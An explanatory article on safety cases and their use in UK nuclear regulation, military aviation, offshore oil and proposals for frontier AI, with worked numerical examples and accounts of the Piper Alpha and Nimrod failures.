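# How the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases for frontier AI draw on nuclear, aviation and other high-risk industries

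## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, other people review it, and someone with authority over the system relies on it when deciding whether to go ahead. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Offshore oil, military aviation, the railways and the makers of self-driving cars adopted the method later, and since 2024 researchers have been trying to apply it to the most advanced AI models.

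### The definition and its parts

Those researchers include the staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. In August 2024 AISI adopted the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, the British military's safety rules for its equipment. The 2007 edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

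The argument comes first because evidence alone does not establish that a system is safe. A contractor who hands over a thousand pages of test results must still argue that they are sufficient, and the ministry expects a fuller argument for systems that are more dangerous, more complex or less familiar. "Structured" means that a reader can follow the reasoning from the overall conclusion down to individual facts and see which steps depend on which.

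*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's current guidance in its online manual ASEMS, allows the evidence to include factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. It ranks deductive arguments first, whose conclusions follow from the evidence, then inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond it, and last arguments that rely on expert opinion or customary practice.

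The conclusion of a safety case applies only to the "given application" and "given environment". A case for driving a lorry on paved roads does not cover driving it through a river. For an AI model, the setting includes who can use it and how, so a case for a model that a company runs on its own servers would not cover publishing the model for anyone to download.

A safe system can still carry some risk. The ministry asks that risks be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

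### Checklists and test reports

The older way of making machines safe was to write rules after accidents. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and the US Steamboat Act of 1852 required owners to test boilers with water under pressure and to fit a safety valve. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) cites figures from Britain, which had comparable acts in the same period. Boiler explosions there fell from 561 in 1866–1875 to 317 in 1886–1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even as maximum pressures in factory boilers rose.

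Rules like these work well when a new machine resembles earlier ones. An inspector can confirm that a required valve is there, but the rules don't cover dangers that nobody has met yet. They also tend to omit the reasons for their requirements, which makes it hard to show that a new method is just as good. Rushby finds this gap in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for them. He did not criticize the results, and reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements given to the programmers.

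A test report on its own records that a boiler held a certain pressure on a certain day, but not whether the test was hard enough, whether it resembled real use or what else could go wrong. Whoever writes a safety case has to answer those questions in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that the developer must argue that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and that the reviewer starts by assuming it does.

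Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent more accidents than rules do, though most practitioners consider the method effective. Rushby worries mainly that safety cases may get too little scrutiny. Whole industries examine a shared standard, but a case written for one system may have few readers outside the team that wrote it, and people who want a system to be safe tend to favour evidence that it is.

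### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

In British defence, the contractor writes the safety case on behalf of the duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for the system's safety. The full case is a large and changing body of documents, so people sign a safety case report, which summarises the case at a given time. A project safety committee reviews the report, together with an independent safety auditor if the project has appointed one. An official with formally delegated responsibility for safety then authorises the report, and by doing so accepts the risks it describes. Some systems also need a regulator's approval.

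Safety case reports are due before the start of trials, commitment to production, entry into service, major modifications and disposal. ASEMS treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, and leaves the duty-holder to decide whether to use the system anyway. The ministry wants the evidence and arguments challenged throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If serious counter-evidence turns up, the project may have to withdraw the system.

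Buhl and colleagues propose much the same division of labour for AI. The company that develops a model writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and the company's board or a regulator decides whether to release the model.

### Two notations

A long argument is hard to check in ordinary prose, so authors often draw it as a diagram. Two notations are in wide use. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. Their elements largely correspond:

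| What the element does | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| States something that is either true or false | Claim | Goal |
| Explains how lower statements support a higher one | Argument | Strategy |
| Points to a test report, analysis or other record | Evidence | Solution |
| States what a step takes for granted | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Gives the reason for accepting a step | Text within the argument | Justification |
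| Fixes scope and the meaning of terms | Text within the claim | Context |

GSN also has two kinds of arrow, one for support and one for context. CAE has fewer symbols, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it for readers new to both notations.

Either kind of diagram can hide a missing step in the argument. Rushby objects that GSN users may connect a goal directly to its sub-goals without saying why the sub-goals establish it, so different readers supply different reasons. He considers CAE stricter, but Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* also makes the argument box optional where the intended readers already understand the step. The Ministry of Defence warns more generally, in ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, that a poorly made diagram can make an argument look more rigorous than it is, because reviewers find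 it easier to examine the boxes that are there than to notice one that is missing.

### A worked example

To take an invented example, a garage wants to install a steel tank for compressed air. The top claim of the safety case is that the tank is acceptably safe to run at up to 10 bar, in this garage, for ten years. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the author has to break it down into smaller claims.

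The first step is decomposition, which splits a broad claim into narrower ones. The author claims that the steel shell will hold at any pressure up to 11 bar and that the pressure inside will never exceed 11 bar. If both claims are true, the tank cannot burst. Concluding that it is safe also assumes that bursting is the only way it could seriously injure someone. CAE authors write such an assumption beside the step as a side-claim, where a reviewer can challenge it. This one is false, because a mechanic who unscrews the drain plug while the tank is full could be badly hurt. The author therefore needs a third claim, about the plug.

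The argument for the claim about pressure is that the safety valve opens at 10 bar and can release 1,200 litres of air a minute, more than the compressor's maximum of 800. The evidence is the valve's test certificate and the compressor's data sheet.

The shell's strength is harder to show, since no one can watch the tank for ten years before it goes into use. Instead an engineer fills the tank with water, pumps it up to 15 bar and holds it there for half an hour. The author then uses a claim about the tank on a test bench to support a claim about the tank in service. This is substitution, or arguing about one thing by way of another that resembles it, and its side-claim is that the resemblance is close enough. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises separating two claims here: what the evidence is (the shell held 15 bar for half an hour) and what it means (the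 shell is strong enough for use).

How far the first claim supports the second depends on how often a bad shell would pass the same test. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby list is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where C is the claim, E the evidence, and P(E | C) the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. If 99 in 100 sound shells pass the water test and only 1 in 100 weak ones does, the ratio inside the brackets is 99 and a pass is strong evidence. If half of the weak shells also pass, the ratio drops to about 2, and the engineer has learned very little from a perfectly genuine certificate.

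A reviewer may accept the certificate but object that compressed air carries moisture, which collects at the bottom of the tank and rusts the steel from the inside. A shell that held 15 bar when new could give way at 10 bar in its sixth year. This kind of objection is called a defeater, a reason why a claim may be false even though the evidence for it is sound. The author could answer it with new evidence, such as a yearly ultrasonic measurement of the wall and a rule for scrapping the tank once the steel gets too thin, or could cut the claim from ten years to two. If neither is possible, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the author record the rust as a residual risk for the decision-maker to weigh.

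Decomposition and substitution are two of five standard steps in CAE. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived such steps from a study of real cases. The tank example also used calculation (the valve and the compressor) and evidence incorporation, which attaches a record such as the certificate to the claim it directly supports. The fifth step, concretion, makes a vague claim precise, for instance by replacing "acceptably safe" with a maximum yearly chance of serious injury.

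### The terms that frontier AI adds

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. Their developers run capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in practice software. Many also publish a safety framework, a company policy that sets out which capabilities the company will test for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Unlike a safety case, which covers one system, a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer making a safety case cannot merely show that it followed its framework, but would also have to argue that the thresholds are in the right place.

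Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer might make into four types:

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause great harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

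They expected developers to start with inability and to move down the list as models grew more powerful.

In its 2024 post, AISI considered full safety cases impossible for models much more capable than those of the time, because too much of the underlying science was unsettled. Researchers have instead written mostly sketches and templates. A sketch is a best guess at the case for one safety method or one system, with the details filled in even where the author has to invent them. For a control argument, the author chooses the monitoring tools and decides what a red team, the people whose job is to break the protections, may try against them. A template lays out the claims and the kinds of evidence they need, and a developer inserts its own tests, thresholds and results.

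AISI expected to need both sketches and templates. Reviewers can find gaps more easily in a detailed sketch, but its guesses tie it to one situation. A template applies more widely, though it gives reviewers less to test. Rushby argued for templates in 2015 because many experts can examine a shared one before anyone relies on it. That would provide some of the scrutiny that a case written from scratch for a single system is unlikely to get.

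## How do nuclear safety cases work in Britain?

Anyone who wants to build or run a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an independent statutory body. The licence requires its holder, the licensee, to produce a safety case, and ONR decides whether the case is adequate. The licensee is responsible for nuclear safety and cannot delegate that responsibility.

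ONR's inspectors judge each case against its Safety Assessment Principles. The edition in force is ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. In July 2026 ONR began consulting on a complete rewrite, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which it hopes to finalise by the end of the year. Inspectors already use a new companion guide, ONR's *Safety cases* (2026).

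### The licence and its origins

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 lets ONR attach conditions to a licence in the interests of safety. *UK Nuclear Safety Cases* (Brookes-Mann, 2017) counts 36 of them. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing safety cases, and Condition 15 for reviewing them periodically. Condition 23, on operating rules, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must use that case to identify the limits it has to keep the plant within.

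Nuclear safety cases are usually dated to 1965, the year of the Act that consolidated the law on nuclear licensing. Parliament had introduced licensing in 1959, two years after a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland. The timing suggests that the fire helped to bring about licensing. It does not show when operators began to write what engineers now call safety cases, so 1965 is a more reliable date for the legal framework than for the practice. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, later described the licensee's duty as submitting a written demonstration of safety and updating it as conditions change.

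### Goals and rules

According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on safety documentation, most licence conditions set a goal and leave the details to the duty-holder. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does the same by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers and regulators usually call ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* contrasts such duties with prescriptive ones, which fix either a number, such as a maximum radiation dose, or the means of complying. British nuclear operators must meet both kinds.

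ONR accepts "relevant good practice", the measures that normally make risks ALARP in similar circumstances, so inspectors and engineers don't have to argue most design decisions from scratch. These measures come from approved codes of practice, regulators' guidance, national and international standards, and established industry practice. A licensee may do something different if it can show an equivalent result. For a novel plant, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument.

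Site selection follows a much stricter rule. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a population test that a proposed reactor site either passes or fails. Planners count the people living within 30 kilometres, in bands one kilometre wide and in twelve slices around the reactor. They give more weight to people who live closer, based on a model of how radioactive iodine would disperse in the air. In unweighted terms, the limits are 5,000 people per square kilometre in any slice and 1,000 in any full circle.

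### One plant from design to demolition

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor on the coast. The plant and its figures are invented, but the steps are the ones ONR expects.

At the early design stage, the safety case is mostly a statement of intent. It identifies the main hazards, sets out the design principles and gives reasons to believe that the finished plant could be safe. ONR may examine a design through Generic Design Assessment before anyone holds a licence to build it. The company then needs a fuller case before construction starts, because walls and pipes are hard to move once they are built. It needs another before it loads fuel, covering the plant as built.

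The company's engineers list everything that could go wrong inside the plant, such as a burst pipe or a fire, and any outside hazards that could affect it, such as a flood or an earthquake. They have to cover shutdowns and maintenance as well as normal running. For each fault, they estimate how often it would happen and what it would do, then work out which functions would keep people safe. In this case, they find that the fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, and that the cooling pumps depend on the electricity grid.

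**Defence in depth.** ONR expects several barriers between a fault and a release of radioactive material, so that a later one can compensate if an earlier one fails. Its principles describe five levels:

| Level | Purpose | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults by design | Reliable grid connection, generous safety margins |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Alarms and automatic power reduction |
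| 3 | Control the faults that the plant is designed to withstand | Automatic shutdown and two diesel generators |
| 4 | Control severe accidents | Portable pump and containment building |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Sheltering and evacuation of local people |

**Design basis analysis.** The engineers choose a set of faults, called the design basis, and show that the plant withstands each one. Our invented company includes every plant fault that it expects to occur more often than once in 100,000 years. The analysis is deliberately conservative. When they analyse a loss of grid power, the engineers might assume that the reactor was at full power, the sea was unusually warm and one of the two generators failed to start. They then calculate whether the other generator can keep the fuel cool enough to stay intact. If it can't, they change the design. However, ONR warns against piling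 one pessimistic assumption on another, because the result may no longer describe the real plant.

**Probabilistic safety analysis.** Design basis analysis shows that the plant copes with the chosen faults, but it does not say how likely a serious accident is. For that the engineers trace what happens if one barrier after another fails, and use realistic estimates for each. Suppose that the plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years on average, and that each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the two fail independently, the yearly frequency of losing all power is

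0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005,

or once in 200,000 years.

Two generators of the same make in the same building are unlikely to be fully independent, because a flood or a bad delivery of fuel could stop both. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The plant then loses all power about once in 18,500 years, eleven times as often as before.

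Staff could still connect the portable pump by hand, and the containment building could hold the radioactive material in. If the pump fails one time in ten and the building one time in five, the yearly frequency of a large release is

0.000054 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0000011,

or a little more than one in a million. For sequences that could cause a large release, ONR's draft principles ask the company to show that each one is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. In the second case the company needs both kinds of analysis, because ONR does not accept a low calculated frequency as enough.

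**Operating limits.** The analysis assumed that both generators were available, so the company has to ensure that they are. It writes a rule that the reactor may run at power only with both generators ready, sets a schedule for testing them, and prepares instructions and training for the staff who would connect the pump. If it must take a generator out of service for unusual work, it has to justify the period of higher risk separately. ONR does not accept the short duration as the only argument.

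International standards require someone independent to verify the safety assessment before the regulator relies on it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects independent review and challenge within the licensee, in proportion to the risk. It wants the people who will run and maintain the plant to help prepare the case, so that it reflects how they actually work. If the licensee has used AI to draft the text or analyse faults, it should tell the reader and check the output.

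Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sample the safety case rather than check every page, concentrating on high risks, new technology and weak evidence. ONR can set hold points, which are stages the company may not pass until ONR is satisfied, and it can restrict or shut down a plant later. ONR's annual report for 2024/25 covers a site licence for the Sizewell C power station, three Generic Design Assessments in progress, and assessments of proposals to run ageing gas-cooled reactors for longer. An inspector's view of whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) can carry great weight, but a court makes the final decision.

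The company updates the safety case as it modifies the plant, and reviews the whole case at least every ten years. In the review, it compares the plant with current standards, looks for ageing and obsolete parts, and examines staffing and management as well as equipment. The review must cover at least the next ten years of operation. If the company can't justify running the plant that long, it needs an adequate case for the time being and a plan to shut down safely. ONR may accept an old plant without a particular upgrade if its closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away.

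ONR also revises its own principles. The 2014 edition followed a review of the Fukushima accident. ONR (2014) reported that the chief inspector found no significant gaps in the previous edition but still recommended checking it against the lessons of the accident.

Safety cases continue while a plant's fuel is removed and the plant is demolished, though the hazards change. *When a nuclear power station becomes a demolition site* (Nichol, 2026) describes Calder Hall in Cumbria, which stopped generating electricity more than 20 years ago and no longer holds fuel. Its managers now worry more about heavy machinery and work at height than about radiation. They have replaced the safety case for an operating power station with a "risk case", which compares all the remaining hazards in one place.

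### Who the case is for

ONR regards the licensee as the main user of a safety case. A maintenance engineer should be able to learn from it why a pump needs testing every month, and a director which risks the company is accepting. But many cases have grown too long and technical to be used this way. ONR's guide lists common problems, including arguments that readers can't follow and authors who don't know the plant, and has an appendix on the failings of a military aircraft's safety case.

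The government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), carried out by a taskforce led by John Fingleton, made 47 recommendations for building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. It called for safety cases to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". ONR accepted this criticism, and its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that the new guide would replace two older ones and help duty-holders return their cases to practical use. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) quotes ONR's assurance that clearer and more proportionate arguments will not compromise standards. The guide dates only from June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether simpler cases are also better.

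### The numerical targets

ONR compares the results of a safety case with a set of numbers that originated with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace-safety regulator. HSE divided risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. It set the upper limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. For both groups, it considered a yearly chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

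The 2014 principles turn this scheme into nine targets, each with two values. Risks above the Basic Safety Level are unacceptable, and risks below the Basic Safety Objective are broadly acceptable. The 2026 draft calls the lower value a Regulatory Focus Level, to make clear that it marks where inspectors should stop and is not a target for the company. These are the draft's main figures for accidents, given as yearly frequencies, with radiation doses in millisieverts (mSv).

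| What ONR measures | Basic Safety Level | Regulatory Focus Level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Any single accident that gives someone on the site more than 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| All accidents at one facility that give someone off the site 0.1–1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| The same, for 10–100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
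| The same, for more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| All accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last row counts deaths on and off the site, including people who die of radiation exposure years later. ONR treats this risk separately because such an accident could affect a whole region or country. A person living near the plant might face a very small risk while the country still faced an unacceptable chance of a disaster.

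None of these numbers has legal force. A new plant should meet the Basic Safety Levels, but an old one might not. ONR lets an old plant that misses them keep operating only if the licensee has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term, and it expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. When the risk is below the lower level, inspectors do not ask for further reductions, although the licensee still has a legal duty to reduce risk.

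In the consultation, ONR (2026) also proposes to relax some of the lower levels. It would raise the level for a member of the public during normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, on the grounds that doses below the new level do not merit regulatory attention. The accident figures above are not among the proposed revisions, but they could still change because ONR intends to update the whole framework after a government panel advises on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

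### An ALARP decision with numbers

Loss of power causes a large release from the invented reactor a little more than once in a million years. Suppose such a release would eventually kill 500 people, and other accidents of similar severity add another one in a million chance each year. The site's total is then about 2 in a million a year, roughly a fifth of the Basic Safety Level for accidents that kill 100 or more people and twenty times the Regulatory Focus Level.

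ONR could tolerate that risk, but the company has not yet met its legal duty. It must ask what more it could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do it.

An engineer proposes a third generator, of a different make, in a separate building on higher ground. Assume that it fails one time in 20 and shares no cause of failure with the other two. It would prevent 95% of the releases that follow from losing power. Over the plant's remaining 40 years, the reduction in the chance of a release is

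0.00000108 × 0.95 × 40 ≈ 0.000041,

or about 1 in 24,000. If the company values each death avoided at £2 million and puts the cost of clean-up and relocation at £19 billion, a release would cost £20 billion in all. Ignoring any discount for future years, the expected benefit is 0.000041 × £20 billion, or about £820,000.

The generator would cost £5 million, six times the benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate. The law does not fix a multiple. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones. The company would have to spend up to £1.6 million under a factor of two, so it could refuse the generator, but up to £8.2 million under a factor of ten, so it would have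 to buy it. The hypothetical plant's risk falls between those two levels, so the company has to explain its choice in words.

ONR would want that explanation anyway, because it regards ALARP as mainly a qualitative judgement. If similar power stations already have a backup generator of a different type, that counts as relevant good practice, and the company can't use the calculation to reject it without an equally good alternative. Nor can the company argue that it can't afford the generator, because ONR holds every duty-holder to the same standard. The company may count lost electricity sales as a cost, but only for the extra time the reactor has to be shut down.

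The answer also depends heavily on how likely the generators are to fail from a shared cause. If the engineers had treated the first two generators as independent, the expected benefit of a third would have been only about £76,000, and even multiplying that benefit by a factor of ten would not have justified the purchase.

The gross disproportion test also has critics. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, cites a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court that called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The 2025 review blamed an overly conservative culture and called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers promised an independent panel on the question. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reported that the panel had a deadline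 of June 2026 and that the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. In late July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings.

Engineers can estimate how often a generator fails, but they can't calculate how much a company should pay to prevent a stranger's death. That is a political choice, and a legal definition would only make it more consistent.

### What the reasoning rests on

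Nuclear engineers understand the physics of the main hazards well. They can calculate how much heat the fuel gives off after shutdown and how much pressure a steel vessel will bear, then check their computer models against experiments. They can list possible faults systematically, because heat, pressure and radioactive material have to follow physical routes through the plant. The list may be incomplete, but a reviewer can check it against the plant's pipes and cables.

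The probabilities have a weaker basis. Engineers have started enough diesel generators to know roughly how often one fails, but nobody has run reactors long enough to measure a one-in-a-million chance per year. That figure comes from multiplying several less extreme numbers, so it is only as reliable as those numbers and the assumption about failures with shared causes. In the invented plant, the least certain number is probably the chance that tired staff fail to connect a pump at night. ONR lists unrealistic reliability claims and poorly supported claims about operators among the common faults of safety cases.

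It also helps that the plant stays in one place. The licensee can use local weather records and population data to estimate who would receive what dose, and it knows which river might flood. It has to update the case when these conditions change, but most of them change over years. A review every ten years would make little sense if the plant's surroundings and behaviour changed every month.

ALARP depends on someone being able to change the design. The company could buy another generator because its engineers knew which barrier was weak and how to improve it, and could estimate what the improvement would cost and achieve. ONR prefers measures that remove a hazard, such as keeping less dangerous material on the site, and these are easiest to adopt while the plant is still being designed.

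When evidence is limited, ONR asks for wider safety margins and a more rigorous demonstration of safety. If the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, its inspectors may give little weight to probabilities and focus on how much harm the plant could cause.

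## How do aviation and offshore oil use safety cases, and how have they failed?

Regulators approve civil airliners mainly by checking them against detailed standards, although lists of industries that use safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues' list, usually include aviation. Air traffic services and the British armed forces do write safety cases. Oil and gas companies in the North Sea had to start writing them after a platform exploded in 1988. The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

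### Airliners, air traffic and military aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate before airlines can fly a new model of airliner. To get one, it must show the regulator that the design meets a long list of requirements, on everything from the strength of the wings to the speed of an evacuation. For systems such as the flight controls, European and American regulators also limit how often a failure may happen:

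| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |

In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

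The figure of one in a billion came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the target equally among them:

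0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm this by test flights. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. As with the diesel generators in the invented nuclear plant, the result depends on the parts failing independently.

An airliner manufacturer's evidence covers only the design. The maintenance company and the airline make separate arguments for their own work, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. The authority thinks this division works because airliners operate in a stable and well-understood setting.

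Air traffic services are harder to standardise because no two airports have the same runways, terrain and traffic. A provider that wants to install a new radar or change a procedure therefore has to argue that the change is safe at that site. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), written for British airports and air traffic providers, sets out a seven-step risk assessment and covers a system from the first feasibility study until its removal from service.

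Military aircraft do dangerous work in changing and sometimes hostile conditions. The armed forces therefore use a single safety case, owned by the operator, to cover the aircraft, its crew, its maintenance and its surroundings. The Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it, so it keeps the regulator organisationally separate from the people who write the case.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. When a second pump broke down that evening, the night shift most likely started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded.

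The Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The platform's walls could hold back a fire but not a blast. Its firefighting pumps did not start automatically, because staff had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipelines while Piper Alpha burned.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion and reported in 1990. Until then, the government had regulated platforms through detailed rules about equipment. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the explosion without finding the failings that led to it. Cullen wanted the companies themselves to work out what could go wrong. The Military Aviation Authority quotes him as saying that a safety case is how "the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities" and is part of a "continuing dialogue"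 with the regulator.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases a legal requirement. An operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, and describe how it managed safety. It could not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows why a safety case has to cover more than equipment. Even if every pump had met its specification, the platform would still have been unsafe with a shift handover that didn't mention that a valve was missing.

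### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out low in the fuselage of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that had just refuelled in the air over Helmand. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

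He concluded that fuel had touched a very hot air duct in a bay beside one of the fuel tanks. The fuel had most likely overflowed from another tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through its joints. A leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The overflow valve and the duct worked as designed but were dangerously close together.

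Engineers had created that danger in stages. They installed the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The ministry began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in 2002, which gave it a chance to re-examine the whole design.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how three organisations wasted that chance. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases of the work. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

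BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the duct, hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

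The safety case also contained plain errors of fact, which the Military Aviation Authority lists in its manual:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such equipment |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
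| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks in a year in 1988, and one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The first error was probably the most harmful, because a reader who believed the bay had fire protection had less reason to ask how a fire might start. The people who flew and serviced the aircraft could have corrected most of the errors quickly. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

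### Why the reviewers passed it

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew.

A long record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If the true rate were one fire in 100,000 hours, the chance of such a clean record would be

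e⁻³ ≈ 0.05,

or one in 20. The record makes higher rates unlikely, but it is a long way from showing that the fire will never happen. The Nimrod's early years also said little about 2006. For much of that time the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, and the air force began to fly it much harder in the late 1990s. There had been recent warnings too. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

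The ministry was also short of money. After a defence review in 1998, its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of that chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, says safety "slipped off the top of the agenda" just as an ageing fleet needed more care.

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This is easier to say after the accident, when everyone knows which of the many open hazards mattered, but the lack of a fire extinguisher in the bay was noticeable without hindsight.

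### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave called the wider problem "paper safety", meaning producing documents about safety instead of making anything safer. He thought many military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and often came from consultants who had never seen the aircraft. Auditors checked whether a safety case had followed the process, but seldom checked whether its conclusion was right.

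Witnesses had already made these complaints about the rail industry at another inquiry led by Lord Cullen. It followed a collision between two trains at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31 people. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

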